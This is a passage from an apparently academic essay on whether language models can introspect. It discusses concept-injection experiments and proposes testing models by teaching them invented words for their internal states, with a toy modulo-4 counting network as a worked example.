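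Lindsey acknowledges that the injected patterns may represent other things in the model besides the intended concept. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the state behind a "wellbeing" probe may mix emotion with style or persona. If it does, the correlation is still high, but "wellbeing" is the wrong name for what the model reports.

Models also answer in human words when no suitable word exists. When Lindsey injected random patterns at high strength, Opus 4.1 detected something in 9 of 100 trials and named things such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania". He suspects it made these up. Lindsey had asked for a concept and the model gave one, although a person in the same position could have said "something I have no word for".

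Dehaene and colleagues report that when a model received ambiguous evidence, its early layers represented the ambiguity, while later layers moved abruptly to one of the possibilities. Such a sudden change is evidence of a boundary in the model itself, because no researcher chose where it should occur. But the two possibilities came from human words, so the method could not have found a boundary between categories we don't name.

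### Teaching new words for a model's states

A test without human labels would have to start with a grouping that comes from the model. Researchers could find possible groupings with one of the earlier rules, for example by checking which states lead to the same later behaviour. They could then teach the model made-up words for a few states and see which other states it applies those words to. Psychologists study children's categories in much the same way.

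The network that counts a's modulo 4 shows how such a test could work. Suppose we add an output that can learn words, and teach it "dax" for the state after "a", which is (0, 1, +1), and "wug" for the state after "aab", which is (−1, 0, −1). These states differ in both the count and m, the record of the last symbol, so the words could refer to either. We then test the state after "ab", which is (0, 1, −1). If the network outputs "dax", it has extended the words by the count, and if it outputs "wug", by the last symbol. The new state is closer to the "wug" example (a distance of about 1.41) than to the "dax" example (a distance of 2), but only the count affects the network's later answers.

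If it answered "wug", the new words would follow a distinction that the network stores but doesn't use. Researchers would therefore need a second test, in which they swap states that share a word and check whether later behaviour stays the same. This is necessary because, as the Spanish passage shows, a model's reports can depend on different things from the rest of its behaviour.

Testing a language model would need further controls. The prompt should stay the same while the state changes, so that the model can't find the answer in the text. The model should also learn words for the proposed grouping more easily than words for random groupings of the same size. The shuffled labels are an arbitrary grouping. Singh and colleagues treat the models' failure on them as evidence against introspection, but a model that could report only its own categories would fail too. The informative comparison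 is between an arbitrary grouping and one that the model uses but people have no word for.

Researchers could train a model to report its states, as Skinner's community teaches people to report theirs. Singh and colleagues cite Rivera and Africa, who trained a Qwen model until it detected 95.5% of injections without false alarms. But enough training could teach a model to report almost any grouping, so its reports might reflect only the grouping the researchers chose. The evidence would have to come from how the model applies a word to new states after a few examples.

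Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models need new words for each other's concepts. Their method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the vector that represents it. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers asked models to explain the new words and then tested each explanation by using it in place of the word. One model offered "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned from very short answers. The synonym makes little sense to a person, but asking the model for a "lack" answer did make its answers shorter.

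The example suggests that a model can group words in ways people wouldn't expect. But people chose the examples that taught the model the new word, and the word describes a kind of answer rather than an internal state. Researchers could adapt the method by choosing examples according to the internal states those examples produce, including states that have nothing in common that is obvious to people. They would then need to check whether the model applies the new word when they put the model into such a state directly.
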